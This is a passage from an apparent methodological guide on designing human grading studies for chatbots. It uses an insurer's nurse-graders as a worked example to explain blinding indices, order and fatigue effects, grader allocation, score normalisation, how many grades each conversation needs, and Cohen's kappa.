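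| 100 with chatbot B | 30 | 50 | 20 | (50 − 30) ÷ 100 = 0.20 |
| All 200 | – | – | 40 | (112 − 48) ÷ 200 = 0.32 |

The nurses recognise both chatbots more often than they would by chance, and A more often than B. The separate rows can show a pattern that a combined index would hide. If the nurses guessed A nearly every time, the index would be strongly positive for A and strongly negative for B, and the two would cancel out. That pattern would show that the nurses expected to see A, but not that they could tell the chatbots apart.

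The index also gives a rough idea of the possible damage. Suppose a nurse scores the same conversation half a point higher when she believes it came from A than when she believes it came from B. If "don't know" has an effect halfway between the two, then:

*error in the gap between the chatbots = effect of believing the label × blinding index = 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16*

A lead of 0.16 for chatbot A could then come entirely from the nurses' beliefs. The insurer could estimate the label's effect by showing other nurses identical conversations with the chatbots' names assigned at random. It should not use the study's own graders, because false labels would affect their later scores.

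Brodeur and colleagues asked their graders to guess whether each output came from AMIE or a clinician. The graders guessed correctly in 59% of cases, guessed wrongly in about 25%, and answered "don't know" in the other 16%, so the index is 0.59 − 0.25 = 0.34. The researchers describe the blinding as robust and say that the correct rate was "only" 59%. That rate is close to the 50% expected from chance because it counts every "don't know" as a failure to guess correctly. When the graders did guess, they were right about 70% of the time.

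With 98 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that index runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The figure may combine the guesses of the three graders for each patient, in which case individual graders may have been less successful. Even so, shortening the lists and rewriting the plans only partially blinded the graders, though they would probably have guessed correctly more often without those steps.

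A high index may mean that graders guessed the source from quality rather than style, just as patients in a drug trial may guess that they received the real drug because they feel better. If the clinic's graders expected an AI to recommend impractical plans, and AMIE's plans were less practical, they could have guessed correctly after judging the plans fairly. The index would be the same if they had instead recognised AMIE first and then marked its plans down.

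Asking graders to give a reason for each guess helps separate these explanations. "It used bullets" points to style, while "it missed the cold remedy" points to quality. The insurer could also check whether A's lead is larger in the conversations that nurses identified correctly. That comparison is only suggestive, because the easiest conversations to identify may also be unusually good or bad.

If the software asks this question after every conversation, the nurses may start looking for clues in the next one. The insurer could instead ask about a sample after the nurses finish grading, though they may have forgotten some conversations by then. It is better to look for clues before the study by having a few people who won't be graders try to sort 20 transcripts by chatbot and explain how they did it. The researchers can then remove any clues unrelated to the criteria.

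## Shuffling the order in which conversations are graded

Chatbot A's conversations were ready before chatbot B's, so the insurer could have had its nurses grade all of A's first. Even with the names hidden, a nurse would then notice the change of style halfway through. Her standards may also have shifted by the time she reached B's. Shuffling mixes the two chatbots' conversations so that changes in her standards affect both about equally.

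### How much order affects scores

The largest set of measurements comes from Pei, Wang and Li's *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (2023), which studied teachers' grading at a university whose marking software lists students by surname. Work graded later got lower scores and harsher comments, and led to more requests for regrading. According to ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment*, the first ten assignments graded usually scored about 3.5 points out of 100 higher than those graded 50th to 60th. When teachers worked from Z to A, students with surnames early in the alphabet did worse, which is good evidence that the order caused the difference.

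Graders can also become more lenient. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 people labelled tweets in sets of 50. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The researchers suggest that the graders were tired or bored. A tired nurse might overlook dangers, which would make the chatbot she graded last look safer. The insurer can't correct for fatigue by adding a fixed amount to later scores, because fatigue seems to make teachers give lower marks but labellers flag fewer problems.

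Graders can also come to agree less over several weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may mean they had stopped reading carefully. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But the students spread their work out more in the later batches, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of fatigue. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were sitting together and talking.

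A conversation's score can depend on the one graded just before it. A mediocre reply may look good after a dangerous one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. One grader for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) thought that scoring several highly subjective texts in a row had led them to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that crowd workers' answers can shift either away from or towards their previous answer. When workers answered yes-or-no questions, they tended to avoid repeating their last answer. In one task, answering yes cut the odds of another yes by about 43% among the more accurate workers. When workers rated translations on a sliding scale, their scores tended to shift towards the previous score. Translations that followed a high-scoring one were rated 0.18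 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. This effect weakened as workers went through a set of 100, perhaps because they were getting used to the scale.

The 0.18 gap is uncertain because everyone who rated a set read it in the same order, so some good translations may have followed other good ones by chance. Mathur and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for each translation's average score, and its result for reliable workers implies a gap of about 0.07. That may be too low, because the averages came from people who read the translations in the same order and so contain some of the same effect.

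Graders also give their first few scores before they know how good or bad the conversations can get. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, had 240 crowd workers score five items, using every possible order. The early scores were closer together than the later ones. Nora might therefore give an outstanding conversation a 4 if she reads it first and a 5 if she reads it fiftieth.

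Graders may also anchor on an early example, keeping later scores too close to its score. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), some crowd workers saw a reference reply with a score of 100 beside the chatbot replies they were rating. The average rating was 72.9 with the reference and 58.9 without it. When workers rated each quality on a separate screen, the averages were 69.0 and 61.3. Agreement between workers mostly rose too, so anchored graders can look more reliable than they are. The first conversation in a study may affect later scores less than this reference did, because the reference stayed on the screen.

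Graders can become stricter even when they aren't tired. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people widened a category once examples of it became rare, even when the experimenters warned them or offered incentives. A nurse who has read 60 safe conversations in a row may start to call a slightly vague dose dangerous. If all 60 came from the safer chatbot, her new strictness would count against it.

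### One grader whose standard rises

Suppose Nora grades all 200 of the insurer's conversations, and the two chatbots are equally good. Her standard rises steadily, so that by the end she gives 0.4 of a point less than she would have given the same conversation at the start. If she grades all of chatbot A's conversations first, she takes an average of 0.1 off A's scores and 0.3 off B's:

*apparent lead for A = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2*

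Adding more conversations would not remove this lead. If she graded 400 and her standard rose by the same total amount, A would still be 0.2 ahead.

If the insurer shuffles the conversations, Nora's drift lowers both chatbots' scores by about 0.2 on average and adds very little noise. If the scores would otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.80, the drift raises it to about 0.81.

There are several ways to mix the conversations:

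| Order | Error in the gap from Nora's drift | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | 0.2 in A's favour | Also reveals each chatbot's style |
| Simple random order | Usually under 0.03, in either direction | Can be unbalanced in a small study |
| Balanced blocks of four | At most 0.004 | A grader may be able to guess what comes next |
| Counterbalanced pairs | Zero if the drift is steady | The first conversation affects how she reads the second |

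A simple random order can give one chatbot more of the early places. This matters little with 200 conversations, but with only 20, the same 0.4 rise in scores would put two equally good chatbots at least 0.1 apart in about 6% of shuffles.

With balanced blocks, each block of four conversations has two from each chatbot, in random order. With 20 conversations, the error could then never exceed 0.04. Nora will also have graded nearly equal numbers from each chatbot if she falls ill halfway through. A nurse who recognises the styles could work out which chatbot the last conversation in a block came from, but mixing blocks of four and six makes this harder.

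In counterbalanced pairs, Nora reads both chatbots' conversations on one scenario back to back, with A first in half of the pairs and B first in the other half. She also switches scenarios less often than in a random order, where she usually has to switch after every conversation. In a random order, she might go from the man with flu to a child's rash and then to a question about blood pressure tablets, and have to check the correct advice each time. When the flu scenario came up again a week later, she would have to check that advice again.

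However, reading the conversations together makes their grades less independent. If Nora learns about the cold remedy from the first conversation, she will read the second one knowing what to look for. Giving her a summary of the scenario beforehand would remove much of that difference. Contrast between the two conversations can also exaggerate a real difference between the chatbots, though it shouldn't create one between equal chatbots if each comes first equally often. Alternating A, B, A, B would not achieve this, because Nora would read B second on every scenario. With three chatbots there are six possible orders, and the insurer should use each equally often.

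A balanced plan can become unbalanced if people drop out. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) compared two ways of processing images. The first four participants started with one method and the rest with the other. The analysis included only three people from the first group and five from the second, too few to check precisely whether the starting method mattered.

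If several nurses grade the same conversations, each should grade them in a separate random order. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers who had all read the translations in the same order, the 0.18 gap shrank only to 0.12. With separate orders, the sequence effects would differ between workers and would tend to average out. The nurses may then agree slightly less with one another, because their scores are no longer distorted in the same way.

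The insurer also has to wait until both chatbots' conversations are ready, or at least hold back some of A's until B's arrive. This matters even more with crowd workers, whose pool can change daily. Smith and colleagues spread their pairwise comparisons over several weeks to reduce the effect of such changes.

### The left and right sides of a pair

When two conversations appear side by side, a grader may favour one side, perhaps because she reads it first. Suppose Nora picks the left-hand conversation in one pair out of five without really comparing them, and judges the other four fairly. If chatbot A is always on the left and chatbot B is equally good, A wins 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of the time.

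Smith and colleagues avoided this by showing the two chatbots' replies in random order at each turn. The insurer could instead put A on the left in exactly half of the pairs. Equally good chatbots would then each win 50% of the time. But Nora's careless choices would still carry no information about quality, so a chatbot that won 70% of her careful choices would win only 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% overall. The insurer could measure the problem by showing her some pairs again, much later, with the sides swapped. If she keeps choosing the left, she is probably responding to the position.

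### Errors that shuffling leaves in place

Shuffling changes when a nurse reads each conversation, but not which nurse reads it. In the insurer's original study, A would still benefit from Nora's generosity because she would read mostly A's conversations. To prevent that, the insurer has to control which nurse gets which conversations, for example by allocating them at random. Shuffling also wouldn't remove the effect of Omar's dislike of bulleted lists.

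Shuffling keeps the comparison between chatbots fair, but it doesn't correct the scores themselves. In the example, Nora's rising standard lowers both averages by about 0.2. If the insurer will buy only a chatbot that scores at least 3.5, it would reject two chatbots that both deserve 3.6.

### Checking whether standards have drifted

Shuffling lets the insurer check whether each nurse's standards changed during the study, without any extra grading. It can divide her conversations into fifths, in the order she read them, and compare the average scores. Each fifth contains a random mix of conversations, so a steady fall suggests that she became stricter. If she had read all of A's conversations first, the same fall might only mean that B was worse.

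A more direct check is to use hidden repeats, conversations that a grader scores early and sees again later under a new number, without being told. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this when two of them labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. Each saw 80 early examples again; one gave the same label to 76% of them and the other to 84%. Even these figures may overstate the graders' consistency, since most examples were easy to call legitimate. The first grader called roughly one example in ten annoying, so perhaps eight of the 80 got that label the first time. Four lost it on the second reading, which may be about half.

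Having a grader grade the same examples twice shows how consistent the grader is, and the direction of the changes shows drift. The first grader was inconsistent but showed no clear drift, since three examples changed from not annoying to annoying and four changed the other way. This grader reported growing more irritated by the phrase, yet called about the same share of recent examples annoying in both batches. The share that the second grader called annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was graded on another day. The batches contained somewhat different papers, which may explain part of the rise. Still, the insurer should not rely on asking its nurses whether their standards have changed.

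A few repeats can show that a nurse is very inconsistent, but they measure drift poorly. Suppose Nora scores ten repeated conversations 0.3 lower on average the second time, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.7. The standard error is 0.7 ÷ √10 = 0.22, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Forty repeats would halve the standard error but increase her reading by a fifth. She is also more likely to remember a 20-message conversation than a single sentence, and if she recalls her old score she may repeat it. The insurer should leave as long a gap as it can between the two gradings and use only her first score in the results.

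Anchor conversations are a fixed set whose scores experts have agreed in advance. The researchers insert them among the ordinary conversations at regular intervals and hide the agreed scores, because seeing those could pull the nurses' own scores towards them, as the reference reply did in Santhanam and colleagues' experiment. By comparing Nora's scores with the experts', the researchers can find a mistake that she makes consistently, which they would miss if they only compared her scores on repeated conversations. All four nurses can grade the same anchors. Wang and Pananjady mention that organisers of large-scale essay marking occasionally insert essays with agreed scores and give feedback to graders who stray from those scores.

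Feedback can change a nurse's standards from one day to the next. In a shuffled study, the change affects the later conversations of both chatbots. If the nurses grade one chatbot at a time and get feedback in between, as VERA-MH's clinicians did, the change affects only the chatbots graded afterwards.

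## Giving each conversation to one grader or to several

Suppose chatbots A and B are equally good and both deserve an average score of 3.5. The insurer hires two nurses, one who marks half a point too high and one who marks half a point too low. The lenient nurse reads 80% of A's conversations and 20% of B's, and the strict nurse reads the rest. The averages are:

*A = 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.8*

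*B = 3.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.2*

A appears to be 0.6 better. As in the insurer's original study, a difference between graders looks like a difference between chatbots, which statisticians call confounding. The error is the difference between the lenient nurse's two shares (0.8 − 0.2) multiplied by the gap in severity between the nurses (1.0). It doesn't depend on the number of conversations, so A would still appear 0.6 better if the nurses graded ten times as many.

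The insurer therefore has to decide how many nurses read each conversation, and which ones. With single-grader assignment, only one grader scores each conversation. This covers the most conversations for the money but gives no second opinion on any of them.

### Three ways to share out the conversations

The table shows what the same two nurses would do to the comparison if each chatbot had 100 conversations, one per scenario.

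| Design | Who reads what | Error in the gap from severity |
|---|---|---|
| Different graders for each chatbot | The lenient nurse reads all of A's conversations, the strict one all of B's | 1.0 |
| Random allocation | A coin toss decides who reads each conversation | Usually under 0.14, in either direction |
| Same grader for each scenario | One nurse reads both chatbots' conversations on a scenario | Zero |

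A team can end up with the first design by comparing new scores with old ones, though nobody would plan it for a single study. Hiring more nurses helps only slowly, because each chatbot's average still depends on the few people who happened to read its conversations.

Assigning conversations to nurses at random gives both chatbots a similar mix of lenient and strict grading, and the remaining error shrinks as the number of conversations grows. The insurer can also cancel out differences in strictness by giving each nurse as many conversations from A as from B.

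Quotas don't help if a nurse's strictness depends on the subject. A nurse who has worked in a poisons unit may be strict about medicines and relaxed about rashes. If she happens to read A's conversations about medicines and B's about rashes, A will get lower grades because of her strictness. If she reads both chatbots' conversations on each scenario she grades, her strictness about medicines affects both of them. Both arrangements are crossed designs, because the same graders score every chatbot.

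Having one grader read every chatbot's conversation for a given scenario takes no extra work with two chatbots, but it becomes tedious with many. In a study the size of *SAFE-Teen*, a grader would have to read 18 conversations about the same teenager before moving on.

### The main test, on machine translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of these designs. The Google team used 181 English documents, each translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13, counting one human translation in each language as a system. Professional translators marked every error they found as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into a score for each segment, usually a sentence. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, scored every system's version of each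 document. This produced nearly 140,000 segment scores.

The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing some of these scores and ignoring the rest. For example, they could pretend that only one translator had read each document. They simulated each design many times and measured how often its results held up:

*stable ranking probability = pairs of studies in which the second confirms every significant difference found by the first ÷ all pairs of studies*

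Suppose a study finds that system 1 is significantly better than system 2, and system 3 significantly better than system 4. A repeat confirms the study if it puts both pairs in the same order, even if its own differences are not significant. If it reverses either pair, the whole comparison counts as a failure. Any two studies are compared twice, with each serving once as the original.

The measure counts a study as perfectly stable if it finds no significant differences, because a repeat then has no significant result to contradict. This probably matters little here, since Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen other measures, including ordinary rank correlations, and the same designs did better on all of them.

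System rankings were much more stable when one translator scored every system's version of a document than when translations were assigned at random. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. Giving each translator the same number of translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from spreading harsh and lenient translators evenly across systems, and the rest from cancelling out a translator's reactions to particular documents.

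The insurer would probably gain less than this, because it has only one comparison to get right, whereas a repeat of the German study had to reproduce every significant difference among 15 systems. But it has no reason to give up even a small gain.

Riley and colleagues also tested whether graders should have equal workloads. Equal shares made results more stable for German, but for Chinese, results were more stable when one translator did most of the work on a set of documents. The Chinese translators disagreed more about single documents but agreed more about the overall ranking once they had each scored the whole set. A translator who scored nearly everything therefore tended to reach the same ranking as a colleague would have, while rankings based on small shares varied more by chance. The researchers still recommend equal shares, with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement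 about individual documents.

The graders in this study were experts who did this kind of work regularly, so nurses using a new rubric might be less consistent. The study had at most three scores for each translation, and it measured only whether rankings repeat, not whether they are right or how good any system is. The simulated repeats drew on the same six or seven translators, so if those translators shared a preference for one system's style, the ranking would look stable but could change with a new group.

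### Correcting for severity afterwards

When the scores are already in, researchers can try to remove severity with arithmetic, which they call normalisation. The usual method is the z-score:

*normalised score = (score − that grader's average) ÷ standard deviation of that grader's scores*

Subtracting a grader's average from her scores removes her leniency, and dividing by her standard deviation adjusts for how much of the scale she uses. In the insurer's original study, the subtraction alone turns A's lead of 0.38 into a deficit of about 0.02.

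Riley and colleagues found that z-scores gave more stable rankings than raw scores or two other corrections. The gain was often small when one translator had scored every version of a document. It was larger when the work had been allocated at random, and for Chinese it could make the rankings as stable as with one translator per document. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because the correction helps most in studies that should not have allocated the work at random.

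Normalisation can also remove real differences. Suppose the two nurses are equally strict and A is a full point better than B. The nurse who reads 80% of A's conversations and 20% of B's will have a higher average than her colleague because she reads better conversations. Subtracting each nurse's average shrinks A's lead from 1.00 to 0.64. If each nurse had read only one chatbot, the lead would disappear. The insurer could recover the full point by comparing A with B within each nurse's scores and then averaging the two results, but only if both nurses read some of each chatbot's conversations.

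*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) showed that this happens in practice. WMT is an annual machine translation competition whose organisers rank systems by z-scores. Knowles removed the human translations from the data and recalculated the remaining systems' z-scores. If normalisation corrected only for severity, their order should have stayed the same.

The order changed in 4 of the 21 rankings where nearly every grader had scored sentences from all the systems, and in 18 of the 25 where graders had read longer passages from only some of the systems. Many of these changes were minor swaps, but some were larger. In one English-German ranking, halving the human translations' scores moved a system from slightly behind a rival to significantly ahead of it, although neither system's raw scores had changed, so a system could gain simply because its graders had also read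 bad translations.

Knowles suggests giving all graders a common calibration set. Because everyone scores the same material, any difference between their averages must come from the graders. WMT collected such sets in 2022. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) found that graders used the 0 to 100 scale very differently even on the same translations. The insurer's anchor conversations could serve the same purpose, but a nurse may be more or less severe on a few anchors than she is elsewhere, especially if the anchors are unusually good or bad.

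### One grade on more conversations

Suppose the insurer can pay for 300 grades per chatbot. It could have one nurse grade each of 300 conversations, or three nurses grade each of 100. Adding a score to the chatbot's average reduces the effect of any one nurse's misreadings and moods, whether the score comes from a second nurse or a new conversation. A new conversation also tests the chatbot on another scenario.

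Riley and colleagues compared one grade on each of *n* documents with two grades on each of *n*/2 documents, keeping the total number of grades the same. One grade per document gave consistently more stable results in both languages.

Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE*, found much the same with crowd workers. Three workers judged each of 360 answers from T5-11B, an older language model, and the researchers repeated the exercise on three days. They used these judgements to simulate studies with one judgement per answer and studies with three judgements per answer on a third as many answers. The model's average score varied noticeably less with one judgement per answer. These were short answers from a single model, so the result is weak evidence about long conversations, but it suggests that the translation result didn't depend on expert graders.

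There is also a mathematical argument for using one grader. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) considers two programs that each give a yes-or-no answer to every item in a test and are scored against labels from people, who sometimes make mistakes. The paper proves that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better program.

As a rough example, suppose each grader is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three graders is then right 89.6% of the time, which increases the measured lead of the better program by 32%. Spending the same money on three times as many conversations, with one grader each, reduces random error enough to make the lead as easy to detect as one 73% larger.

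One exception to the theorem matters for chatbots. The theorem can fail when obtaining a new item takes a lot of effort compared with labelling it. A simulated user can produce another conversation with almost no effort, while a nurse may need ten minutes to grade it. But in AMIE's clinic study, each new case required another patient with an appointment, so it made sense to have three internists grade each case.

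If several people grade each conversation, the insurer has to combine their answers carefully. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns that scoring against a panel's majority vote can rank two programs in the wrong order when a single grader's answers would have ranked them correctly.

The same can happen with opinions about a chatbot. Suppose 60% of panel members find each of chatbot A's replies clear. Everyone finds half of chatbot B's replies clear, but only 40% find the other half clear. On average, a member finds 60% of A's replies clear and 70% of B's. If a large panel judges each reply by majority vote, however, all of A's replies pass and only half of B's do. Averaging the panel's answers avoids this. A majority vote makes more sense for a question of fact, such as whether the chatbot approved more than the maximum dose.

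### Why some studies recommend many ratings per item

Another group seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that 5 to 10 ratings per item are not enough for many common measures, and that the best use of a fixed budget can be to collect as many as 100. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, also say that the usual three to five raters are often too few.

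These researchers studied a different task, in which human raters label items such as social media comments, for example by saying how toxic each one is. Two models then label the same items, and the better model is the one whose labels are closer to the humans', so the raters never judge the models' output.

For some measures, the answer key includes how much people disagree. If half of all readers would call a comment toxic, a good model should reproduce that split. One rating can't show whether a comment divides people evenly or nearly everybody finds it toxic, so the researchers need many ratings of each comment. The insurer's nurses score the chatbots' conversations directly, without such an answer key, to find out which chatbot has the higher average.

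*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that the best number of ratings per item depends on the measure. The study fitted a statistical model to each of five sets of human labels and used it to simulate comparisons. When the measure was accuracy, which only requires a model to match the most common human answer, the cheapest reliable design used one or two ratings per item on four of the five datasets. When a model had to match the full range of human answers, the cheapest reliable design used between 40 and 240 ratings per item.

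One of the datasets contains safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. There, the design that needed the fewest ratings to match the range of opinion used 500, with 80 per conversation, so it covered only about six conversations. So few could be enough in the simulation because it made one model worse by adding the same proportion of random error to its answers on every item. Real chatbots don't fail so evenly. Six conversations might include no questions about medicines, and a chatbot that is dangerous only on that subject would then look safe.

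Both papers rely on simulation, and neither group tested its recommendations by collecting new ratings. Homan and colleagues say their method could be adapted to ratings of a model's outputs, which would be closer to the insurer's problem, but they did not do that analysis.

### Graders per conversation and graders in the study

Advice about how many graders to use often confuses the number who score each conversation (*k*) with the number in the whole study (*G*). If each conversation goes to one grader, *k* is 1, but *G* can be 3, 10 or 100.

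Their effects can be worked out from the sum that makes up a score. Suppose both chatbots face the same *N* scenarios, and the same grader or graders read both conversations on a scenario. Severity and scenario difficulty then cancel out of the gap between the chatbots. If the graders share the work equally, what remains is:

*variance of the gap = 2 × taste ÷ G + 2 × chatbot-by-scenario ÷ N + 2 × noise ÷ (N × k)*

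Taste here is how much graders differ in their liking for a particular chatbot. Chatbot-by-scenario is how much a chatbot's quality varies from one scenario to another, apart from the scenario's general difficulty. This variation was included in noise in the sum for a single score. Noise here is whatever is particular to one grader's reading of one conversation. Each term has a 2 because both chatbots contribute to it. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the gap.

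Each term shrinks only when the insurer adds more of what that term depends on. Adding graders per conversation reduces only the noise, and if the insurer cuts scenarios to make up for the extra graders, *N* × *k* stays the same and the noise doesn't fall either. For illustration, suppose the variances are 0.05 for taste, 0.20 for chatbot-by-scenario and 0.50 for noise. The insurer pays for 300 grades per chatbot in every row of the table.

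| Graders in the study (*G*) | Graders per conversation (*k*) | Scenarios (*N*) | From taste | From scenarios | From noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 0.1000 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 1 | 300 | 0.0333 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 0.0333 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 1 | 300 | 0.0100 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | 0.121 |

With three nurses, the standard error is about the same whether each conversation gets one grade or three. Going from three nurses to ten cuts it by more than a third with the same number of grades. If the insurer kept the same three nurses, the standard error would never fall below 0.183 however many conversations they read, because reading more conversations doesn't average out the nurses' individual tastes.

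The opposite extreme is bad too. If fifty nurses all graded the same six scenarios, each chatbot would still get 300 grades, but the standard error would be 0.268, nearly all of it from the choice of scenarios.

The balance depends on the variances. If the variance from taste were only 0.005, three nurses would give a standard error of 0.089 with one grade per conversation and 0.103 with three. The number of scenarios would then matter more, which strengthens the case for one grade per conversation. The formula treats the nurses as a sample from a larger group whose opinions count equally. If the insurer cared only about the views of its own three medical advisers, their tastes would be part of what it wanted to measure.

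An unequal workload reduces the benefit of a large team. Suppose one of ten nurses grades half of the conversations and the other nine split the rest equally. Her taste then has so much influence that the ten nurses are worth only about 3.6 nurses with equal workloads. This can easily happen on crowdsourcing sites where people take as many tasks as they like. In early tests for *GENIE*, careless workers sometimes completed up to half of the tasks.

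Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that ignoring who gave each rating can be misleading. In one of their datasets, a different group of people had labelled each batch of 20 comments. When the researchers treated the ratings of different comments as independent, 500 ratings were enough for a reliable comparison on several measures. When they took the groups into account, some of those measures needed 2,500. The task was again matching human labels, so the fivefold increase doesn't carry over to chatbot studies. The same problem arises there, though, because twenty scores from one person contain less information than twenty from different people, and a significance test has to allow for that.

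The formula leaves out the need to train each nurse, and ten half-trained nurses may produce more noise than three well-trained ones. The insurer's best plan is probably to hire as many nurses as it can train properly, give them equal shares of the conversations, and have the same nurse read both conversations on any given scenario.

### What one grade per conversation costs

With only one grade for each conversation, the insurer can't measure how well its nurses agree, so it can't show readers how consistently they applied the rubric. If Nora gives a conversation a 2, nobody can tell whether the conversation was poor or she misread it. The comparison between chatbots may still be sound, because such mistakes largely average out.

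Careless graders are also harder to spot when each conversation has only one grader. Researchers often find them by looking for people who disagree with everyone else, which is impossible when no two people have graded the same thing. Khashabi and colleagues used test questions instead. They replaced some outputs with correct answers and others with answers to different questions, which looked plausible at a glance but were almost always wrong. In a translation study, test questions made up 10% of the material and helped the team identify and remove 5 of 88 graders. Test questions identify people who aren't reading, but not a nurse who reads carefully and misunderstands the safety criterion.

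A single grade is also a poor basis for a decision about an individual conversation. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians grade 90 conversations three times each because they wanted to check an automated grader against the clinicians' consensus on each conversation. If they had only wanted to rank their three chatbots, grading 270 conversations once each would probably have been better.

The most serious problem arises with rare failures. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations contain dangerous advice. A nurse catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones:

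*reported failure rate = 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8%*

The reported rate is almost three times the true one, and most of the flagged conversations are safe. Grading more conversations would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong figure. If three nurses graded each conversation, made independent mistakes and decided by majority, the reported rate would be 1.0%. Riley and colleagues' finding that one grade per conversation is best doesn't apply here, because it concerns rankings. If the nurses make the same mistakes with both chatbots, the safer one should still rank higher, but an insurer deciding whether either is safe enough needs the true rate.

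### Grading a random subset twice

The insurer can recover much of this information by having a second nurse grade some of the conversations. Suppose each of its four nurses grades both chatbots' conversations on 25 of the 100 scenarios. The insurer picks six scenarios at random from each nurse's 25 and sends two of them to each of the other three nurses. This gives 48 conversations a second grade and raises the total from 200 grades to 248. Grading every conversation twice would take 400.

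Every pair of nurses now has eight conversations in common. If Petra did all the second readings, the insurer would learn how well each of the other nurses agreed with her, but not how well Nora agreed with Omar. Spreading the second readings among the nurses also gives each of them 24 shared conversations, which is enough to identify a nurse whose scores bear little relation to anyone else's.

The insurer has to choose the scenarios at random, because choosing difficult ones would make agreement look worse than it was across the study, and choosing easy ones would make it look better. The nurses shouldn't know which conversations will get a second grade, because they might read those more carefully. The insurer should also spread the second readings over the whole study rather than doing them all in the first week, when the training is fresh.

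The insurer can use the two sets of scores to estimate the noise in the formula. It subtracts one nurse's score from the other's for each conversation, then removes any consistent difference between the nurses. If the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, their variance is also 1.0. Each nurse's score contributes half of that, so the noise variance is about 0.5. With 48 conversations, the standard deviation is accurate to within roughly 20%. The insurer can also calculate the reliability of a single nurse's score and use the Spearman-Brown formula to predict how much adding a second or third nurse would improve reliability.

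The insurer should count each conversation once when it calculates the chatbots' averages. It can use only the first grade or average the two, provided it decides which before seeing the results.

The subset is too small to correct the failure rate. If 1% of conversations are dangerous, 48 conversations may not include any. The insurer should send a second nurse every conversation that the first nurse flagged as dangerous, which will expose most of the false alarms. It should also send a larger random sample of the unflagged conversations, to look for dangerous ones that the first nurse missed. It has to leave the flagged conversations out of its calculation of overall agreement because it did not choose them at random.

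## How agreement between graders is measured

After a second nurse regrades 48 of the insurer's conversations, the insurer has 48 pairs of scores. Readers of its report will want a number that shows how consistently the nurses applied the rubric. Researchers use several formulas to calculate this number, and the results can differ widely for the same scores.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of conversations to which two graders gave the same answer. It is easy to understand, but graders can agree by chance. If Nora and Omar each marked a random 95% of conversations "no harm" without reading them, they would still agree about 90% of the time.

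Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this when two graders sort the same conversations into categories:

*kappa = (raw agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Suppose Nora and Omar each read 100 conversations. Both see harm in 2 and neither sees it in 90. They split on the other 8, with each nurse flagging 4 that the other passes. Their raw agreement is 92%. Each nurse flagged 6 conversations, so if they had flagged 6% at random, both would have said "harm" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of the time and "no harm" 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 88.7% agreement, allowing for rounding:

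*kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29*

If both nurses had instead seen harm in 46 conversations, neither had seen it in another 46, and each alone had seen it in 4, raw agreement would again be 92%. But the agreement expected by chance would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.84.

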